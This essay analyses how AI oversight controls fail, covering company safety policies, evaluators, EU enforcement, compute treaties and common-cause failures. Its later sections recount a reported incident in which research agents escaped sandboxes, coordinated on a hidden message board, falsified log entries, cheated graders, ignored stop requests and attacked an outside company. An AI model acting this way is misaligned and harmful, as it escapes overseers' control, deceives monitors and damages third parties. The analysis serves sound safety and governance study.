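Suppose a control works only when five conditions are met, and each is met 90% of the time, independently of the others. The control then works about 59% of the time (0.9^5). Perfect information would raise that to only about 66% (0.9^4). If the sanction works 20% of the time and the other four conditions are still met 90% of the time, the control works about 13% of the time (0.9^4 × 0.2). In practice the conditions affect one another, since a company answers questions more carefully when the person asking can fine it.

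### Release gates that companies set for themselves

A frontier safety policy explains how an AI company will keep the risks of its most advanced models acceptable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the earliest, which included a release gate, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to pause training if its models outgrew its safety procedures.

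Anthropic dropped that pledge in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

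The pledge had always been conditional. Williams and Freund point to a clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

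Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to delay only in certain circumstances. Most of these involve "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or are likely to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. If effective computing power ordinarily grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled pace.

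| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay until it does |
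| A competitor adopts one clearly better safeguard at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

A binding promise would matter most in the situation described in the last row. That situation also led Anthropic to rewrite the policy. Anthropic wrote that the situation hadn't yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

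Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Their decision needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing. The policy sets no penalty for breaking it, so the main sanction is damage to Anthropic's reputation. The board can also change the policy, and Anthropic revised it four times between February and July. Not every revision loosened it; in April, for example, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

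The timing of reviews is a further weakness. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis and can keep using the model in the meantime. Outside reviewers receive a report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the decision.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive. They would rather a company admit its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't honour. They also value Anthropic's new Risk Reports, which also cover some models that the company uses only internally, so the public may learn more than before. But the policy now restrains Anthropic less, and Williams and Freund note that the company will mostly be "grading its own homework".

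### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before frontier training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

Requiring a safety case reverses the burden of proof. Under an ordinary gate, training continues unless somebody finds a danger, whereas under a safety case requirement it stops unless somebody makes a good argument that continuing is safe. Both rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but inconclusive tests stop training only if a safety case is required.

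In most industries, engineers write a safety case about something they can inspect. A case for continued training concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, so the evidence has to come from earlier or smaller models. OpenAI had already used such evidence in August, when it kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Smaller runs are informative if behaviour changes gradually with size, but they may show no sign of a dangerous ability that appears only in the large model.

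Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations ask developers for similar arguments, which become harder to make as models improve. At first, a developer may be able to show that its model couldn't carry out serious sabotage unnoticed. Once the model could, the developer has to rely on restricting it, monitoring it, and finding evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive. Anthropic expects that AI may eventually do much of the research behind the risk assessment, and advises analysts to consider that AI systems may have manipulated key evidence.

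Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its Claude Opus 4.6 model hadn't reached a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Subjective assessments are a particular problem when the assessors work for the company that wants to continue.

Some conditions are much easier to check than a model's inclinations. For example, OpenAI kept some of its paused work on hold until the work had moved to more secure environments, and an engineer can check whether it has. A safety case based on such facts can support quite strong conclusions about where a model can act, but weaker ones about what it would do there.

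Someone also has to judge the argument, and without an outside reviewer, the developer would be judging its own. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside researchers often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model may cause serious harm while the company uses it internally, long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Apollo Research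 argues that tests of a final version couldn't have caught this problem because it arose much earlier.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, so that they can report on risks whose details it can't make public.

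How much the public learns depends on who controls publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, and that Anthropic's position seemed to have changed three days later. Anthropic disputed the description, telling Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

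Companies have legitimate secrets, and a description of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. But information relevant to a model's risk can overlap with what a company considers crucial intellectual property, according to another of Reuters' sources. A reader who learns that a report contains major redactions can't tell whether the missing information would change the conclusion.

Evaluators also have to be independent. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose work Anthropic will fund directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Anthropic's own criteria exclude evaluators who hold its equity or depend on it financially. Accenture is probably too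 large to depend on one client, but it could still lose valuable business by publishing findings that damage Anthropic.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. As one of the four, Apollo Research stands to gain from demand for embedded evaluators, though its argument about final tests doesn't depend on who makes it.

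Employees who speak to evaluators may also face risks. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason, employees who fear dismissal will probably tell evaluators less, even if the contract promises full access.

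Evaluators add to what is known about a model, but companies still decide what to train and release. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. Publishing the findings can partly make up for this, because customers, investors and legislators may react to a bad report.

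In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but the requirement won't cover models that companies train and use before then. An audit can block a model's release only if someone is required to act on a bad result.

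### What the European Commission can order

The European Commission has the strongest powers of the authorities considered here. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it can request documents under Article 91 and, if the answers aren't sufficient, evaluate the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher.

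So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq. Some concerned safety and security, while others, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data.

The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which agents from both companies had hacked other organisations. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that each company received two requests for information and that the Commission had their replies on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission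 spokesperson confirmed only the requests. If proceedings open in December, they will start about five months after the attack on Hugging Face, although the Commission had no enforcement powers for the first few weeks of that period.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models in testing, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. On this reading, the Commission can act against a model in testing only after it has got out.

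The Commission may have grounds for acting earlier. KultureGeek notes that Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks from developing them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with Californian and EU rules, covers its released models and, in some cases, the risk that a model in internal use gets around oversight. So OpenAI accepts that the rules apply to some internal use, but exactly what they cover remains unsettled.

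The fines may be too small to deter a company that expects large gains. Suppose a company with yearly sales of €30 billion could earn an extra €1.5 billion by skipping a safety measure and releasing a model sooner. The maximum fine would be €900 million, so the company would still gain €600 million even if it were certain to be fined. If the chance of a fine were one in three, the expected fine would be €300 million. Withdrawing the model from the EU would be a much stronger sanction, but the Commission hasn't tried it against either company.

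Using that sanction would cause political friction. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and that the investigations could increase tensions. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said a company shouldn't put a system it calls very dangerous on the market. Ordering a company to keep such a system off the market would test how much friction the Commission is prepared to accept.

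### Compute limits and treaties

European law doesn't stop someone outside Europe from training a dangerous model if they keep it off the European market. A limit on computing power could cover every country that agrees to it.

Suppose a treaty caps each training run at 10^26 calculations. A chip that can perform 10^15 calculations a second, and achieves 40% of that in practice, contributes 4 × 10^14 a second. A site with 10,000 such chips would take about 289 days to reach the cap, while a site with 100,000 would take about 29. Inspectors who visit every three months would probably notice the smaller site's run but could miss the larger site's. They would need either continuous records or chips that report their activity, as well as the location of every chip.

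*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium because states that control the supply have some control over what others can build. It recommends monitoring shipments, keeping inventories, and adding features that reveal a chip's location. These measures are mainly meant to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, but inspectors enforcing a treaty between great powers would need much the same inventory.

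"Superintelligence Strategy" is sceptical of a voluntary moratorium on advanced AI because militaries want the abilities it would forbid, including hacking. Each side would therefore suspect the other of secret work and continue its own development. The paper calls a treaty without verification "toothless".

A simple model shows how verification and penalties fit together. Let *G* be what a state gains from an undetected violation, *L* what it loses if others detect the violation, and *p* the probability of detection. If obeying is worth zero, the state does better to obey when

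*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If a state would gain 90 from an undetected violation and lose 10 if caught, inspectors have to detect more than 90% of violations to deter it. If the loss rises to 90, they need to detect just over half. A superintelligence might give a state a decisive military advantage. The gain from a violation would then be enormous, and a treaty would need nearly perfect inspection, a very severe penalty or both. States may also overestimate their chance of escaping detection.

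*G* needn't be positive, though, because a state that expects to lose control of its own superintelligence gains nothing by building one secretly. So agreement among governments about that danger would help a treaty as much as better inspection would, at least while they still agreed.

Hendrycks and colleagues' objection applies mainly to promises that nobody can check or enforce. They favour transparency and verification between rivals. They suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a site's code and report only whether it complies, without revealing its secrets, an idea they consider speculative but increasingly plausible. Relying on AI inspectors would bring back the capability gap, since both sides would have to trust an AI to recognise a violation that a more capable AI may have helped to hide.

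### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues rely more on threats than on promises. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project, because its superintelligence would endanger them whether or not the state kept control of it.

A rival might begin by spying on an AI project, then secretly corrupt its training data or model, and then openly attack its cooling or power supply with computer viruses. It could go further and bomb the data centre or threaten something unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think no state can fully protect a project from this. Underground data centres would take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones and would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

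This sanction requires no court. Each state gathers information through espionage and authorises itself to act. But the threshold for action is vague. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary AI services, yet they list defining the thresholds for escalation among the "wicked" problems that have no clean solution.

One argument is that a state can expect sabotage if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk. Suppose three rivals watch a harmless project, and each has a 5% chance per year of wrongly deciding to attack it. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one attack is about 14% a year (1 − 0.95^3). More observers make a dangerous project harder to hide but also make a mistaken attack more likely.

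Training runs are unpredictable, so a developer may mistake secret sabotage for an accident. This helps hide the attacker, but the developer then learns no lesson from the attack. A developer could also blame an ordinary fault on a foreign power and retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make their willingness to sabotage well known and agree on the steps of escalation in advance. These measures would reduce the risks but not remove them.

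Some proponents of deterrence present it as a way to postpone superintelligence, and don't expect the standoff to last for decades. The standoff could fail quickly if automation speeds up AI research. In their example, research becomes ten times faster, so a decade of development takes a year. An intelligence service that needed six months to detect and assess a project would then miss progress that would have taken five years at the earlier pace.

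### Acting before the system exists

The strongest argument for institutional controls is that they can be applied before anyone has trained a model that could recognise a test, persuade an auditor or find a flaw in its permissions. Inspectors enforcing a compute limit still have to outwit smugglers and uncooperative officials, but governments have long experience of dealing with such people.

Luuk lists six conditions that must all hold for a fast AI catastrophe, beginning with the existence of a superintelligent agent. A successful halt on training would prevent the catastrophe by removing that first condition. Luuk prefers limits on knowledge and action, but a successful halt would work even if those limits failed.

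The advantage applies more to controls on training than to institutional controls in general. When a regulator withdraws a model, the model already exists and may have made itself hard to replace. Auditors, too, usually examine a running model.

Even a decision about a future AI system may depend on present ones. Anthropic worries that AI systems widely used at AI companies could manipulate how developers train later systems. If a company asks its current model whether to train the next one, flaws in the current model could distort the decision.

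A halt also has to keep working. If the chance that somebody secretly breaks it is 2% each year, the chance of at least one violation over twenty years is about 33% (1 − 0.98^20). Not every violation would produce a superintelligence, but if one did, inspectors would then face an opponent more capable than they are.

### Capability gaps and human incentives

One can find out where a limit on these controls comes from by asking whether the limit would remain if AI were no more capable than its overseers.

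| Limit | Part due to the capability gap | Part due to human incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on tests | A model may recognise or manipulate them | Developers choose many of the tests and profit from good results |
| Too little time | Automated research may outpace inspectors | Authorities delay action that would be costly |
| Competition | A more capable AI is a bigger prize | A developer or state that stops alone may fall behind |
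| Secrecy | AI may help to hide violations | Companies protect trade secrets, and states protect military ones |
| Weak enforcement | Small, until a system can resist withdrawal | Breaking a rule may pay better than obeying it |
| Capture | AI advisers may influence those who write the rules | Those who benefit help to write the rules and pay the auditors |

Competition, secrecy, weak enforcement and capture mostly come from human incentives. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that competition could lead officials in an AI race to accept a more than 10% risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. That is more than 30,000 times the risk of igniting the atmosphere that the physicist Arthur Compton set as acceptable before the first nuclear test, which was three in a million.

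Regulatory capture is harder to identify, because a company can support a rule for good or bad reasons. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announced that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements and would support state laws until Congress acted. A company might ask for this because it wants to be careful without losing to less careful competitors, or because it expects to shape the rules in its own favour. OpenAI's position on particular provisions would be better evidence of its motives, especially its position on provisions that let somebody outside the company stop a training run.

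Williams and Freund write that company policies served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU. Basing laws on these policies can be useful, since companies know what is technically feasible. But if a law only requires a company to follow its own published policy, the company can weaken its legal duty by revising the policy.

Larger fines and independent funding for auditors would reduce the problems caused by incentives. They would help less with a model that can detect when it is being tested, because even a developer trying hard to find a dangerous ability might miss it.

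## Do controls at different levels make up for one another's failures?

Controls at different levels can make up for one another's failures if they fail for different reasons. Adding more controls of the same kind helps very little if one cause defeats several of them at once. Both patterns appeared in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got past several barriers and broke into Hugging Face.

### Three controls that each miss 10%

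Suppose the software company checks its agent with three controls, and each misses 10% of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, all three miss 0.1% of harmful actions (0.1^3 = 0.001).

Now suppose that a single cause defeats all three controls in 5% of cases, while each still misses 10% overall. In the other 95% of cases, each control misses about 5.3%. The chance that all three miss is then

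0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053^3 ≈ 5%,

which is about 50 times as high as before. This is a common-cause failure. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so improving the individual controls in other respects barely reduces it.

| Controls in place | Harmful actions that get past all of them |
|---|---|
| Three that fail independently | 0.1% |
| Three with a common cause of failure | 5% |
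| The same three, plus a fourth with the same common cause | 5% |
| The same three, plus one that misses half of all cases for unrelated reasons | 2.5% |
| The same three, plus one that misses 10% for unrelated reasons | 0.5% |

A mediocre control that fails for its own reasons is therefore worth more than an excellent one that fails along with the others.

The company can't find a common cause by testing its controls separately, since each would miss 10% of harmful actions whether or not there was one. If the company instead plants 100 harmful actions while all three controls are running, and there is a common cause, about five should get past all three, and the chance that none do is only about 0.6% (0.95^100). But the planted actions have to include whatever triggers the common cause, which is hard to arrange if nobody has thought of it.

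### What controls can have in common

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models, infrastructure or decision pipelines. They give this as a reason to investigate such dependence, but don't estimate how common it is. The software company could have several shared causes of failure like these.

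| Shared cause | Controls it could defeat together | Controls it affects least |
|---|---|---|
| One AI model does all the monitoring | Live monitoring, log review, and a release gate that uses their findings | Permissions |
| The logs are incomplete or false | Log review, release gate, withdrawal | Permissions, compute limit |
| Managers want to release the product quickly | Approval, permissions, release gate | Compute limit, if outsiders enforce it |
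| The system can mislead people | Approval, monitoring, release gate, withdrawal | Compute limit, and permissions that nobody widens at the system's request |

Controls at different levels are often less independent than they look. The company's release decision is separate from its monitoring and made by different people, but if those people rely on the monitor's reports, they won't learn about any type of misbehaviour the monitor can't recognise.

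The gate can still make up for a monitor that is merely unreliable. Suppose the agent misbehaves in 40 runs before the company decides on a release, and the monitor has an independent 10% chance of detecting it each time. The monitor misses about 36 of the 40, but it has a 98.5% chance (1 − 0.9^40) of detecting at least one, which may be enough to delay the release. A tactical control that fails in most runs can therefore still support a good strategic decision. This helps only if the agent did nothing irreversible in the earlier runs.

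### The warnings before July's intrusion

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models it didn't plan to release. Their agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep many of them off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent left a note for others on a shared internal service on 12 May, and agents gradually came to use the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet.

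An internal team noticed some of this in late May. But the leaders who dealt with a security problem on the same service in early July didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

On 26 June, agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator access to the service. A security tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using the service to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

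The agents' heavy traffic then put the service out of action on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered how far the agents had got and took the service offline. They blocked the weakness they had found and rebuilt the service, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents had reached the internet again by the early hours of 8 July.

The main intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

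OpenAI learned the answer from a different alarm. Its security tool detected unusual activity inside the company's systems on 19 July, and the investigation led to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI made its public announcement five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| When agents got past the control in 2026 | What it should have prevented | Who noticed, and when | What people decided | When the restriction ended |
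|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Messages between agents, and internet access | An OpenAI team, in late May | No halt until the July outage | No restriction |
| 26 June | Administrator access to the shared service | OpenAI's security tool, a day later; responders found the full extent on 5 July | To let the test continue, then to take the service offline | Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Internet access and attacks on outside systems | Hugging Face, which cut the agents off on 13 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | To end the tests, shut down the main model and pause some training | OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August |
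| September | Internet access by a research model | OpenAI, within the month | To pause training of its most capable models | 1 October |

Axios described the events before the intrusion as several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The three warnings had a common weakness, because what one team knew didn't reach the people who dealt with the next warning. They therefore can't be treated as independent chances to find the whole problem. If they had been independent, and each had a 50% chance of leading OpenAI to the whole problem, at least one would have done so about 88% of the time (1 − 0.5^3).

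Hugging Face's defences were more independent, since another company ran them with its own staff and logs. They cut off the agents a week before OpenAI knew the agents were its own. By then, the agents had already copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, so this layer limited the damage but didn't prevent it.

### How several layers failed together

OpenAI ran the hacking tests with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do at their most capable. That was sensible, since safeguards would have hidden some of their abilities. But this one strategic decision removed several tactical controls at once. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, the instructions OpenAI gives its products to stay within bounds, and the automated reviewer that checks risky actions. The monitors that read models' reasoning didn't cover these tests either.

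OpenAI later estimated what the missing safeguards would have done. In preliminary experiments, running the agents with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced their tendency to attack systems outside their task more than 100-fold. The automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the intrusion.

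OpenAI made these estimates itself, after it knew what had happened. An earlier page might not have led anyone to stop the test, since staff had let it continue after the June alarm. Multiplying the estimates together would also be a mistake, because a team that turns off one safeguard for a test will often turn off the others.

The shared service was another common cause, because the barriers separating agents from the internet and from one another both relied on it. Agents that could misuse the service got past both. OpenAI concluded that every security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls. It is now limiting network access separately in the sandbox and in the computer cluster around it, so that a breach of one doesn't open the other.

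Communication between the agents made the layers even weaker. Suppose a system has three barriers, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past each one. If 1,200 agents work alone, the chance that any of them gets past all three is only about one in a million. If they share what they find, all of them can get past a barrier once one agent has found a way. The chance that at least one agent finds a way past a given barrier is about 70% (1 − 0.999^1200), so the chance that they get past all three is about 34% (0.70^3).

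This calculation oversimplifies by assuming that every agent can try every barrier, but the scale is realistic. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents reached some milestones together that they couldn't have reached alone. An agent with a large budget left for its run assigned work to others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to produce information for the group.

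The agents' own restraint was another layer of control, and it sometimes worked. A few agents read the message board and declined to take part. Another paused because the action would affect a real company outside its task, but it continued after a second agent posted "GO". So the message board weakened the agents' restraint as well as the barriers around them.

Another company's model may share some of these faults. Anthropic's agents also hacked other organisations that summer, and METR notes that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

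### Strategic decisions rest on tactical evidence

The decision to resume the hacking tests on 7 July depended on what responders had found over the previous two days. They had repaired the weakness they knew about. The decision looks reasonable given what the people in charge knew, but much less reasonable given what others in the company had seen in May.

A failure that nobody catches can also make later failures more likely. OpenAI trained the model behind most of the intrusion during the weeks when the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. In other parts of training, agents had received rewards for cheating. OpenAI later reviewed one training run and found that serious forms of unauthorised communication became much more common as training went on. It thinks this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July. So when a tactical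 check misses cheating in training, the effects can reach the next model as well as the current run.

The investigation after the incident relied on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' runs, many of them millions of words long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They couldn't read all this themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to that model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

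The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. They noticed no deliberate lies but weren't confident that they would have detected one.

More than 7% of the records contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, though all the examples the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if those logs differ from the records that METR read. Anyone who bases a decision on the logs would need to know which ones are reliable.

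A second analysis by another company's model would have removed one of these shared causes, if OpenAI had been willing to let that model read the records. It wouldn't have helped with false entries, for which the investigators would have needed a log from a system that the agents couldn't reach.

The investigation also didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were effective, which is the most important question for deciding whether to restart training. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, all about the agents' behaviour. The investigators did think the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations to establish whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs and whether a developer's remedies would address the causes. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or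 months. A company that loses money every day its training is paused will be tempted to decide about restarting before then.

### Tactical controls need strategic backing

The June alarm succeeded as a tactical control until someone had to act on it. The tool detected the activity within a day, and people identified its source. But the staff seem to have had no rule for stopping a test when agents communicated and probed the network without permission. They may also have expected a hacking test to produce alarming activity.

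OpenAI has since begun to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate. It is also building a system that automatically ends a test if the people it pages don't respond. These measures are strategic because they set in advance who may stop a system and when.

Rules about blame matter as much as formal authority. Suppose that stopping a run costs the software company $20,000, and the engineer on duty thinks there is a 5% chance that an alarm is serious. If a serious incident would cost $2 million, letting the run continue has an expected cost of $100,000, so she should stop it. But if her manager will blame her for the $20,000 and nobody will blame her for an incident that surprised everyone, she has a personal reason to let it run. Only the company can change that incentive, and it has to do so before the alarm.

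An order to stop also depends on knowing what is running. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that all work involving the main model and closely related models was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still in light use. Shutting down a model also doesn't remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model had used material from earlier agents' activity to regain administrator access. OpenAI had lost control of its tests for days but kept the power to end them, which fits Chin and colleagues' point that people can lose control at one level without losing it at others.

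Checking also takes computing power and staff time. The METR investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, and OpenAI raised the investigators' processing limit tenfold so they could finish. Whoever sets a company's monitoring budget therefore limits in advance how many actions its monitors can examine.

Strategic decisions can also reduce the number of attempts that tactical controls have to stop. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and some of these were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. If OpenAI had removed them, or rewarded agents for reporting that a task couldn't be done, far fewer agents would have had a reason to look for a way out. OpenAI has since started training its models to stop safely when a task can't be done.

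### The September pause

In September, after the first round of repairs, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before it resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access. Internal use of the models resumed the same day, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

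OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists three kinds of problem that its agents found: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks. These problems were in much the same barriers that OpenAI had set out to strengthen after July, so the added layers had gaps too. The pause was useful because it gave OpenAI time to find them. In July, it restarted after fixing the weaknesses the agents had already used, whereas this time it also searched for others.

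The search for gaps had its own shared cause of failure, because OpenAI used its strongest existing models to run it. A model that becomes more capable during training may find a gap they missed. Repeating the search as training progresses would reduce this problem, though the model in training could still be more capable than the models testing its environment.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs. This makes OpenAI's estimate about July somewhat less reassuring. OpenAI's monitors would have caught the early activity only if the agents hadn't found a way to avoid them, and these agents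 were unusually persistent in looking for one.

OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected to its agents, after a broad review of past activity. The review gave the company better evidence for deciding what to train and under what conditions.

### Agents that were easy to notice

The July agents made mistakes that a far more capable system might avoid. They generated enough traffic to cause an outage. They described their attempts at deception openly in their written reasoning. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. They also got in one another's way and sometimes ignored requests to stop.

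Many agents had already worked out the correct answer by cheating. Their largest mistake was to believe that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the grader. OpenAI's version didn't make that check, so the answer alone would have earned them full marks.

A system that understood its situation better, wrote nothing incriminating and kept its traffic low would have set off fewer of the alarms that eventually exposed these agents. The known incidents can't show how often people would catch such a system, because they include only the cases somebody noticed. Suppose clumsy and skilful intrusions are equally common, and people notice 80% of the clumsy ones but 5% of the skilful ones. Clumsy intrusions would then make up about 94% of the known cases.

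The incidents don't show that a full set of safeguards would fail against more capable systems either, since OpenAI had turned off so many of them in July. But shared causes of failure will probably matter more as the capability gap widens, because a plan that no reviewer can understand can get past approval, monitoring, log review and most release gates. The share of cases in which one cause defeats every control, 5% in the earlier calculation, might rise to 50%, and adding a fourth or fifth reviewer would hardly reduce it.

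Most of the remaining independence would then come from controls that don't depend on understanding the plan, such as keeping the machines off every network or not training the system at all.
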